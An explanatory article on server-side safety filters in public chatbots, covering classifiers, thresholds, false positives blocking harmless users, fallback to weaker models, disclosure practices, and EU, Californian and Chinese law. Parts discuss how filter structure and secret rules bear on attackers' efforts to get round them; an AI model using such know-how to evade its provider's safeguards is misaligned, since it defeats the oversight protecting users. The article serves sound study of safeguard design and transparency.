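# Server-side safety filters in public chatbots and the secrecy of their rules

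## What a server-side safety filter is and what it can keep from users

A server-side safety filter is a check that runs on a chatbot provider's computers, outside the main model (the large language model that writes the answers). The filter reads what the user sends, what the model writes back, or both. When the text resembles something the provider forbids, the system intervenes, most often with a refusal. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all run such filters and describe in general terms the subjects they cover, such as malware, dangerous biology or the sexual abuse of children. Providers usually keep secret the word patterns, training data and cut-off scores that settle a particular case. The common defence of this secrecy is that people who know a rule can get round it. The strength of that defence depends on which details are kept secret, and from whom.

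### From message to answer

When a user sends a chatbot a message, it goes to the provider's server, where an input check scans it before or while the main model starts on an answer. The check stops some requests at this point. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules* (2026), an audit of models against their own stated safety policies, describes one such case. A tester used Microsoft's cloud service Azure to send OpenAI's model o4-mini a question about hunting down a human being, and Azure's filter returned an error before the model had generated anything. The audit counts this as a refusal by the provider because the model had no part in it.

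The input check may cover much more than what the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for one of the company's most capable public models, lists stored memory, web search results, files and material from connected services among the inputs its filters check. Text that someone else wrote can therefore set off a filter in a user's conversation.

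If the message passes, the main model writes an answer, and output screening checks that too. On Azure, Microsoft runs both the prompt and the answer through a group of classification models. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety courses, explains in an introduction to the subject that the input check detects attempts at misuse, while output screening catches unsafe text before the user sees it. Neither check makes the other redundant, because an innocent-looking question can still draw out a dangerous answer.

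Output screening is hard to time because chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A provider can hold back the whole answer until the filter has checked it, but users then wait longer. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) calculate the total delay as the time taken by the prompt filter, the main model and the response filter, plus two network delays if the filters run as an outside service. They cite measurements of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different filter models.

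By default, Azure collects a streamed answer in pieces and checks each piece before releasing it. Users can notice the resulting delay without knowing its cause. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, participants tried to work out why answers stalled almost as soon as they began, and came to suspect Azure's content filter. One of them switched the filter to its asynchronous mode, which releases text at once while the filter runs alongside it, and the answers arrived at "lightning speed". Microsoft says this mode adds no delay, but readers may see forbidden text before the filter has dealt with it.

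Most exchanges pass through these checks unchanged. When a filter fires, the provider can respond in several ways. It can refuse outright. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a manual for its business customers, describes a filter that empties the answer field and gives the main model no feedback. The provider can also replace the answer with a stock sentence. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how three chatbots handled questions about the 2024 elections in Europe and the United States, quotes one of Copilot's: "Looks like I can't respond to this topic."

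A third action is fallback, which passes the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking techniques to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also has filters, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some of the requests they catch fall back again and others are blocked.

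The provider can also base its filtering on the account rather than the message. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes "offline detection", which works outside the live conversation, and a stricter boundary for accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same words and get different results.

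### Refusals that the main model has learned

Filters are only one source of refusals. Developers also train the main model to turn down certain requests, for example by rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer. The model can therefore still refuse requests with every filter switched off. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers attacked the main model without the classifiers that normally protect it. The company notes that the results measure only one layer of its defences.

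A model can also be trained to give a partial answer instead of refusing outright. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it calls safe-completions, with GPT-5. The model learns to give as much help as the safety policy allows, so it may answer a question about biology or hacking in general terms and leave out the actionable detail. A vague answer about viruses may therefore come from the model's training rather than a filter.

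Stanusch and colleagues call the added layer "active" moderation and the trained behaviour "passive" moderation. Users often can't tell the two apart, because a sentence such as "I can't help with that" may come from either, so outsiders have to infer the source. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures, in as many of the six official languages of the United Nations as each model supports. They sorted the refusals into three groups: error messages in place of an answer, "canned" refusals that recurred word for word across many different questions, and "generated" refusals, which were all the rest. They assume that errors and canned refusals come from filters and that generated ones come from training.

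That is a sensible assumption, but it could fail in both directions, because a model can learn to repeat one stock sentence and a provider could vary the wording of its filter's notices. The method also needs thousands of answers, so an ordinary user with only one can't apply it.

Error messages can also mislead. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek often refused with the message "Content Exists Risk" and labeled the request invalid, although the researchers had formatted it correctly. Some apparent refusals are unrelated to safety. In the study's first round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 attributed 103 of its 166 refusals to length.

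### Word lists, patterns and classifiers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. A pattern describes a family of strings, such as several spellings of a term. Both take little computation and are predictable, because the text either matches or doesn't. Neither considers meaning, so they treat a nurse and a poisoner who use the same word the same way, and they miss spellings that nobody foresaw.

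A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden class. It learns from examples of acceptable and unacceptable text and can respond to phrasing that isn't on any list. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect harmful outputs or requests for restricted biology tasks. Some classifiers, called exchange classifiers, judge the answer together with the conversation that led to it, and others, called probes, read the main model's internal activations instead of its text.

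Providers mix these types. In an example from Microsoft, an Azure customer had added a pattern that matched any one of three Chinese characters followed by the character for "hand". The pattern blocked an input that Azure's own classifiers, in the same error message, had marked "safe" for both hate and self-harm. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes combining classifiers for text, images and audio with human review and with blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery.

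Classifiers handle context better than word lists do, but they can still react to particular words regardless of context. Google reports in its guidance for developers on safeguards that its Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, at first gave higher scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. Words such as "gay" or "muslim" had appeared so often in abusive training examples that the words themselves raised the score.

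The type of filter also affects what a provider would have to publish to reveal its rules. A word list can be published as text. A classifier's rule exists as a very large set of numbers, its weights, so publishing it in full would mean releasing them. Google has done so with ShieldGemma, a family of downloadable classifiers for four kinds of harm. Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety* reports that with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also downloadable, the developer writes the policy and the model applies it at the moment of use. In that case the rule is written in plain words and is separate from the model that enforces it.

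### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Somebody has to set a threshold, the score at or above which the filter acts. In an example from Google's manual, the filter gave an answer a 0.95 probability of being dangerous content, which is high on Google's scale, and blocked it. The same answer scored 0.11 for hate speech, which is negligible on that scale.

Google's service for business customers can weigh the likely severity of a harm as well as its probability, while its simpler interface for developers uses probability alone. Google's *Safety settings* notes that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes something worse. Developers can change the filters' thresholds or switch the adjustable filters off, but the filters against core harms, such as dangers to children, stay fixed. People who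 use the Gemini app get no such controls, so Noels and colleagues ran their Gemini questions a second time with the filters at a default setting.

At any threshold, the filter flags some harmless exchanges (false positives) and lets some harmful ones through (false negatives). How much each kind of mistake matters depends heavily on how rare harmful exchanges are, and the effect is hard to judge by intuition.

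Take an invented service that handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 0.05% of the rest. That sounds excellent. But 0.05% of 9,999,900 harmless exchanges is about 5,000, so the filter raises about 5,095 flags in all, and the share of them that are right is

95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%, or about 1 flag in 54.

The other 53 flags fall on people who did nothing wrong. For half the flags to be right at the same catch rate, the filter would have to flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges, instead of one in 2,000 as it does now.

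With a higher threshold, the filter needs stronger evidence before it acts, so it raises fewer false alarms but lets more harmful exchanges through. A lower threshold has the opposite effect. The figures below continue the invented case.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99 | 1 | 50,000 | about 1 in 500 |
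| As above | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | about 1 in 54 |
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 500 | about 1 in 7 |

With a given classifier, which row is best depends on how many harmless users the provider is willing to inconvenience for each harmful exchange it stops. A better classifier would improve all three rows. If the feared harm is a biological weapon, the trade-off in the top row may seem worthwhile. Anthropic describes the filters on Fable 5 as intentionally broad, and defends the false positives in biology by saying that misuse there could be catastrophic. A provider's safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose to catch disguised harmful ones too.

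The action a filter triggers matters as much as its threshold. Giving 5,000 people an answer from a slightly weaker model does them little harm, but suspending 5,000 accounts would be a scandal. A provider that suspended accounts on a single flag would be wrong 53 times out of 54.

### What a provider can disclose and what it can hide

"Secrecy" is too blunt a word for what a provider withholds. At least six things are open to disclosure:

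1. that a filter exists;
2. the subjects it covers;
3. that it acted on this particular request;
4. the reason, for instance the category of harm;
5. the wording of the rule, meaning the written policy that defines what is forbidden;
6. the patterns, the threshold or the classifier's weights.

A provider can reveal any of these and withhold the rest, except where one implies another, as a notice that the filter acted implies that it exists. Google's business service gives developers the category and the scores and lets them choose the threshold, but it also has a code for prompts blocked for an unspecified reason. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the manual for developers who build on Claude, every refusal by a classifier has a marker. The marker usually comes with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation, but both fields are empty for some refusals.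 The refusal notice does not include a score or threshold, and Anthropic does not publish how flagged requests are routed for each model.

A filter has a hidden rule if its patterns, threshold or training data are unpublished, whether or not users learn when it acts. A hidden decision is an intervention that the affected user is not told about. Anthropic's refusals are visible decisions under a hidden rule, because the developer learns that a classifier intervened, and generally on what subject, but not where the boundary between allowed and blocked requests lies. In the Claude app, users see a notice of the switch to another model and a label naming the model that answered.

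The secrecy of a filter's decisions and the secrecy of its rules can change independently. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic at first silently weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, then switched to an open downgrade after protests. That made the decision visible, but Anthropic could do it without publishing anything about how it picked out the requests. Some decisions are only partly visible. A user who reads a canned refusal knows the request was refused, but may well attribute the refusal to the model's own judgement when a filter was responsible.

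A provider can keep a filter's rule hidden because the filter runs on its server. If the filter ran on the user's phone or laptop, a patient person could copy the file and inspect it, as has happened with rules found on users' devices. With a server-side filter, the user only sends and receives text. Khatri and colleagues describe an attacker in this position as having "black-box" access, with no view of the weights, the training data or the internal workings. The provider can also change the rule without sending anything to the user's device. It can still choose to disclose the rule, as the downloadable classifiers from Google and OpenAI show. Users can also observe the filter's effects even when the rule is hidden. Each request is answered, blocked or changed, and the developers on OpenAI's forum came to suspect a filter from a pause alone.

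## What providers publish, what they withhold and what the law requires

Providers name the subjects of their filters and usually tell the user, or at least the developer, when a filter has stopped a request. A few documents also give the wording of a rule. Thresholds are mostly public only in products where the customer sets them.

### Claude Fable 5

Developers report a new model's tests and safeguards in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is one of the fuller public accounts of a working filter. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, so the filters distinguish the public product from the restricted one.

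The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and frontier AI development. Anthropic defines the last subject quite narrowly, with examples such as pretraining pipelines and chip design, and expects that the classifiers won't affect most AI research.

When one of these classifiers fires, what the user learns depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers and the user sees which one. In the programming interface (API), which other companies use to build products on Claude, the classifier blocks the exchange by default and the developer receives a category for the refusal. The developer then decides whether to try another model and what to tell the user, so someone using Claude through another company's app may never learn that Anthropic's filter intervened.

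The card also outlines how the cybersecurity filter works. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic describes in general terms how it gathered the training examples. It does not publish the examples, the scores at which each stage acts or how the two results are combined, and these details determine which requests are blocked.

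ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, gives a rough idea of where that boundary lies. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The filters nearly always notice sustained offensive work, at least in this test, but the test doesn't measure how often they stop harmless work. On that point, Anthropic admits that it put coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner.

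The company has since published something close to the wording of the rule. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four bands and gives examples of each:

| Band | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, debugging malware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), writing exploits | block for now |
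| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many, block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | patching, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | allow |

The blocks in the third band make up the safety margin. Anthropic warns that the examples describe what it intends the classifiers to do and that it may change them. A security analyst can use the list to predict roughly how the filter will treat a task, but cannot tell which low-risk requests fall inside the margin.

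Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, publishes a more precise rule on searching for software vulnerabilities. The model may look for them in source code, but the filters block the same search in compiled programs because attackers more often have only the compiled version. Anthropic also reports a wider safety margin for the new model and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but it does not say how wide the margin is.

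Refusal notices have become more informative over about a year. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's API returned only the status "refusal", and developers had to write their own message. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explained that a block meant the filters had matched the request to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic now has five categories: cyber, biology, frontier AI development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and general harms. The main model's own refusals return the same status, as Anthropic notes in a billing guide for Fable 5. The category identifies a classifier's block, and without it a developer may be unable to tell that block from the model's own refusal.

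Anthropic also charges for some refusals, to make large-scale attempts at circumvention more expensive. It bills requests that a classifier stops before any output if the category is biology, frontier AI development or extraction of reasoning. It explains that these are the categories where, as of September 2026, it measures few false positives. Early refusals for cybersecurity or general harms are free, which suggests that harmless requests trigger those two filters noticeably more often, though Anthropic publishes no false-positive rates for them.

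Even a disclosed decision can become harder to notice as a conversation goes on. Developers can set the API to switch models automatically after a refusal. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement model. Those responses lack the marker that shows a handover, because no model refused on that turn. Each response still includes the name of the model that wrote it, but developers have to check that field every time to notice the switch.

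### OpenAI's notices

OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a check can delay the answer, which then continues if OpenAI can provide it safely. Otherwise, the product may not show the answer. OpenAI adds that a notice of a check does not in itself mean it has found a violation. This caveat is fair because many flags fall on harmless users when harmful requests are rare.

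OpenAI also sends some flagged requests to a different model. *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for developers, acknowledges that legitimate work may trigger this. The API's logs and a notice in the command-line tool show which model answered, and OpenAI promises the notice "soon" on all its products. When OpenAI wrote the page, some users could still be moved to another model without a notice.

The consequences for accounts are less predictable. If suspicious cybersecurity traffic "exceeds defined thresholds", OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models, and requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". OpenAI discloses here that thresholds exist, but not what they are. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can cut off one person. If they don't, the whole organisation may lose access because of one customer's requests.

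For biology and chemistry, OpenAI can block an identifier from all future GPT-5 requests, and it says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. It also says the enforcement criteria may change as use changes and new models appear. A mistaken block does far more harm than a refused answer, and the person affected has less information to act on.

### Products with scores and adjustable thresholds

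Companies that buy access to a model often learn more about its filters than people who use the chatbot. Google's developer products, for example, provide scores and adjustable thresholds. Microsoft's Azure rates hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Customers can choose the level at which the filter blocks content, but need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off.

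Providers are evidently more willing to reveal a filter's scores when a mistake would be embarrassing than when it could be catastrophic. OpenAI has a free classifier, the Moderation API, which developers can run on any text. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, they can also request moderation scores along with the text a model generates. These scores cover general categories such as violence and self-harm. For its extra checks on biology and hacking, OpenAI documents notices and error codes instead. Google makes a similar distinction by keeping its filters for core harms fixed.

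The customer who chooses a chatbot's filter setting may not be the person who uses the chatbot. Slack, the workplace messaging service, lets workspace owners and administrators set the safety filters on its AI features to Maximum, Default or None. Default targets prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. Maximum also targets profiling of employees, such as questions about a colleague's performance. Slack says that it may modify or block requests, and that in most cases an AI-written reply redirects the user. An employee who gets a bland answer has no sure way to tell which setting the employer chose.

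| | Anthropic (Fable 5) | OpenAI | Google (developers) | Microsoft (Azure) | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Published | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| Notice | Answering model named in apps; refusal status in API | Notice of extra checks; rerouting shown in logs and some products | Returned to the developer | Returned to the developer | Usually an AI-written reply |
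| Reason | Category, missing for some refusals | Safety message or error code | Category and score; some blocks unspecified | Category and severity | Depends on the reply |
| Rule text | Bands with examples for cybersecurity | Usage policies | Definitions of categories | Definitions of categories and severity | Short descriptions |
| Threshold | Secret | Secret | Customer sets the adjustable ones | Customer sets it | Three named settings |
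| Error rates | Results on its own tests | Results on its own tests | Customers can measure them | Customers can measure them | None given |
| Appeal | Report form; verification programmes | Support; Trusted Access | Customer changes the setting | Customer changes the setting or applies for more | Administrator changes the setting |

Outsiders can check a filter more thoroughly if it returns scores. Researchers compare classifiers by trying every possible threshold and recording, for each, what share of the flags are right and what share of the harmful texts the classifier catches. They summarize the results in a figure called average precision. Without scores, an outsider can measure the filter only at the threshold the provider chose. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report from a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners,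 that outsiders could not calculate average precision for Azure's API or GPT-4, because neither returned the necessary probabilities. Azure reports a severity band for each category, which is more informative than a yes or no but still coarse.

### Filters that anyone can download

Developers can test open-weight filters themselves instead of asking the provider how they behave. Meta first released its classifier Llama Guard in December 2023. It takes a conversation and a written list of hazards as input and outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the hazard it found. A developer can use the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score, choose a threshold and measure both false positives and false negatives. On Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of 4%, against 15.2% for GPT-4 in the same role. Meta left GPT-4's average precision blank, for the reason that François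 and colleagues give.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies the developer's written policy and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so a reviewer can see which clause it cites. However, language models' written explanations do not always reflect how they reached their answers.

Anyone can inspect these filters, but nobody can read a rule off the 8 billion weights of Llama Guard 3. Downloading a filter does allow unlimited private testing. Auditors can run a million harmless questions through the filter, but attackers can do the same with harmful ones. François and colleagues see a net gain from openness, by analogy with security software, where many experts hold that publishing tools helps defenders more than attackers. They also value control over updates, because a closed filter can change while a developer is relying on it.

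A company can still keep its filtering rules secret when it uses a classifier with public weights, such as Llama Guard. It can run the classifier on its own server with a private list of hazards and an unpublished threshold, without disclosing which filter it uses.

### Verification and appeals

Some providers leave the rule secret but relax it for people who prove that they have a good reason. Anthropic already did this with its 2025 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, when Anthropic let some users work with models whose output the classifiers didn't restrict. Its present scheme for security work is much more elaborate. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, it has three tiers:

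| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | individuals and organisations | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | organisations, up to 75 users | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | testing critical systems such as power grids | organisations, up to 25 users | none; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

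People on Anthropic's free plan can't apply. An individual applicant needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A small penetration-testing firm without an industry accreditation has to show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and either a recent piece of redacted client work or a reference. All members must accept data retention unless Anthropic has exempted them. Anthropic forbids some work in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks and extortion, and warns that approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

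Anthropic has a similar programme for the life sciences. OpenAI offers Trusted Access for Cyber to professionals and organisations doing authorised work, and a biology version for researchers at approved organisations. These programmes address the complaint that hidden rules obstruct experts who defend against attacks. They also reveal a little about the rules, since readers can infer from a tier's description what the ordinary filter would block. They are less help to a student, or to a novelist with one question about poison, because such people have no professional record to submit and are unlikely to hand over a passport scan for a single answer.

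An appeal concerns a particular decision. In an e-mail to a customer about its verification programme (copy hosted by the website Fintable), Anthropic (2026) invites users who suspect a false positive to submit details through a form. Staff then review the block and use the feedback to refine the filter. Rejected applicants to the programme can apply again after seven days.

At OpenAI, a thumbs-down on a response helps improve the system but does not immediately lift checks on the account. People whose clearly harmless requests are repeatedly blocked can write to support, and OpenAI asks them to include the exact safety message. This kind of appeal depends on the user being told about the block, since someone who received a quietly weakened answer would have no message to quote and probably no idea that there was anything to appeal.

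The companies offer these remedies voluntarily. Anthropic reserves the right to limit or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaches its policies. The law determines whether users can insist on a notice or a reason.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, contains the duties most directly relevant to a filter's secrecy, if they cover chatbots. Article 14 requires intermediary services, such as hosts and platforms, to state in their terms any restrictions on the information that users provide. They must describe their moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic decision-making, in plain language. The article does not require them to publish a word list or a threshold.

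Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, or suspends their service or account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must cover the facts relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground and the available redress, as precisely as the circumstances reasonably allow. A platform therefore can't cite only "community standards", though it may withhold the classifier's score.

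Article 15 comes closest to requiring providers to publish error rates. It requires intermediary services, except small firms, to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate.

Chatbots fit this scheme awkwardly. The act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. Saved conversations, uploaded files and custom chatbots that users share with the public seem to qualify, but the chatbot's answers do not, because the provider's model writes them. The act also defines moderation as action against information that users provide, so a filter that refuses to produce an answer does not clearly count as moderation. A check on the user's prompt could arguably count, since the user provided the prompt, but a refusal usually leaves the prompt in the saved conversation.

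The argument that Article 17 applies is much stronger when a provider suspends an account over what the user typed, because the article lists that restriction, though the service must still count as hosting. The right to an internal complaint under Article 20 is narrower still, as it applies only to platforms that spread users' content to the public.

The EU's Digital Services Act could also cover ChatGPT through its search feature. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million at which the European Commission can designate a search engine as very large. A designated company must assess its risks, undergo independent audits and explain how its algorithms work if the Commission asks. Designation would therefore let a regulator examine the filter, but it would not by itself entitle users to reasons for a refused prompt,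 because Article 17 applies to hosting services.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose information, mostly to authorities or business customers. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission's unit for supervising such models) and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to do more, including adversarial testing and reducing serious risks. The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

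Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, criticises the EU threshold and its American and British counterparts for basing duties on the computation used to train a model. None of them attaches a duty to the computation used to answer users, which is the stage at which server-side filters operate. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing that stage and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial use, but warns that this is little evidence of how well they hold up against determined opponents.

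A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties and lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one example of a safety measure. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. For models with systemic risk, signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that describes the safeguards and their limitations. They publish summaries of these documents when the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks, but may leave out anything that would undermine the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

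The code thus reflects the argument for hidden rules, at least where the public is concerned. It does not require companies to show that a particular omission protects a particular filter. The regulator can ask for more information, and Article 78 of the act requires it to protect any trade secrets it receives. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

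The act does little for ordinary users. Article 50 entitles them to know that they are dealing with an AI system. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but only those based on the output of high-risk systems in fields such as credit or employment. The refusal of a chatbot prompt won't normally qualify.

### The GDPR and trade secrets

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision covered by Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

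The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The credit agency resisted explaining its assessment, citing trade secrecy. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula or an algorithm would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

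The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret. A company that invokes secrecy must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

This is an important precedent for hidden rules because it treats an explanation as separate from the rule. A provider could tell a user that repeated requests about a certain kind of malware led to a suspension, and that the account would still be open without them, but not disclose the classifier.

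But most filter decisions probably fall outside Article 22. Few courts would treat a refused question or an answer from a weaker model as seriously as a refused loan. Losing an account that someone needs for work could be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. So could a lasting risk rating, such as the one behind OpenAI's stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher risk, because it resembles a credit score more than a single refusal. Even where Article 22 does not apply, Article 15 lets people request the personal data a company holds about them, which would probably include a rating attached to their account.

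### California's two laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model that covers its intended uses, the general restrictions on its use and the results of their risk assessments.

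SB 53 lets a company redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. These rules are stricter than the European code's, since a reader at least learns that something is missing and roughly why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them, which could matter if a developer's filter did not work as described.

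Users don't learn from any of this why a chatbot refused a request. Under the California act, providers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 lists that act and the European code among the regimes its compliance framework serves. Some governments also learn about filters less formally, through confidential testing such as that done by Britain's AI Security Institute.

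SB 243, also in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which the law defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity. Whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT qualifies depends on how a court reads the definition.

An operator may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the operator has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it on its website. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it made and how it detects suicidal thoughts. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least 1,000 dollars per violation.

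The law requires an operator to explain part of its filter publicly. Secrecy has little benefit here, because a person in crisis is unlikely to study the protocol for weaknesses. But "details" is a vague word, and nothing in the law clearly extends it to classifier scores.

### China's standard

China regulates how filters work internally far more closely. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023, and TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, turned them into testable requirements. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but public chatbots must register with the authorities, who use such standards to judge whether a chatbot is safe.

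TC260-003 calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords. It should include at least 200 for each of eight risks under "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Companies also need two sets of at least 500 test questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% in the other, which covers sensitive but permissible matters such as China's political system, history and customs.

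Of the laws discussed here, only the Chinese rules put numerical limits on both false negatives and false positives. The 5% limit on false refusals applies to permitted test questions that are deliberately close to forbidden ones, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. A 5% rate would be terrible in ordinary traffic, where it would mean half a million mistaken refusals in 10 million harmless exchanges. Companies assemble the test questions themselves, within categories set by the rules.

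The document requires providers to act against a user, for example by suspending the service, if the user enters illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in one day. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no such threshold. A Chinese user can know how many flags lead to a suspension without knowing which words cause a flag.

Companies in China submit their list of blocked keywords and their test questions to the state when they register, and the Interim Measures let officials demand an explanation of the algorithm and its training data. Users are entitled to general information about the service and to a complaints channel with published procedures and response times. The rules give users no right to see the keywords, and no clear right to learn that a keyword caused a refusal.

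## Theory: when hiding a rule makes it harder to get round

The European code and California's SB 53 both let companies withhold details on safety grounds. Cryptographers take nearly the opposite position and try to design systems that stay secure even if an enemy knows the design. A filter can only partly meet that standard, and the value of keeping its rule secret depends heavily on how often an attacker can try to get round it.

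### Kerckhoffs's principle and open design

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. The modern form of his principle is that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt messages. *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) gives a practical reason for openness, which is that outsiders who study an algorithm find weaknesses its designers missed.

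Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computer systems in general in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of open design, protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism, only on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it. Saltzer and Schroeder added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret, but that reason applies less to a server-side filter, which the provider never distributes.

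Both principles allow keys to be secret. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than algorithms. People can easily use different keys at different times and places, so a leaked key does limited damage. And if a computer picks the key at random, people can calculate how much effort it would take to guess it.

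The hidden details of a classifier make a poor key because they are hard to replace and nobody can calculate how many guesses an attacker would need. To change the classifier, the provider has to retrain and retest it. A new threshold is quicker to set, but it also changes which harmless requests the filter blocks. The number of guesses can't be calculated because the rule isn't random. It has to pick out harmful requests, so an outsider can work out much of it from common sense and the published list of subjects.

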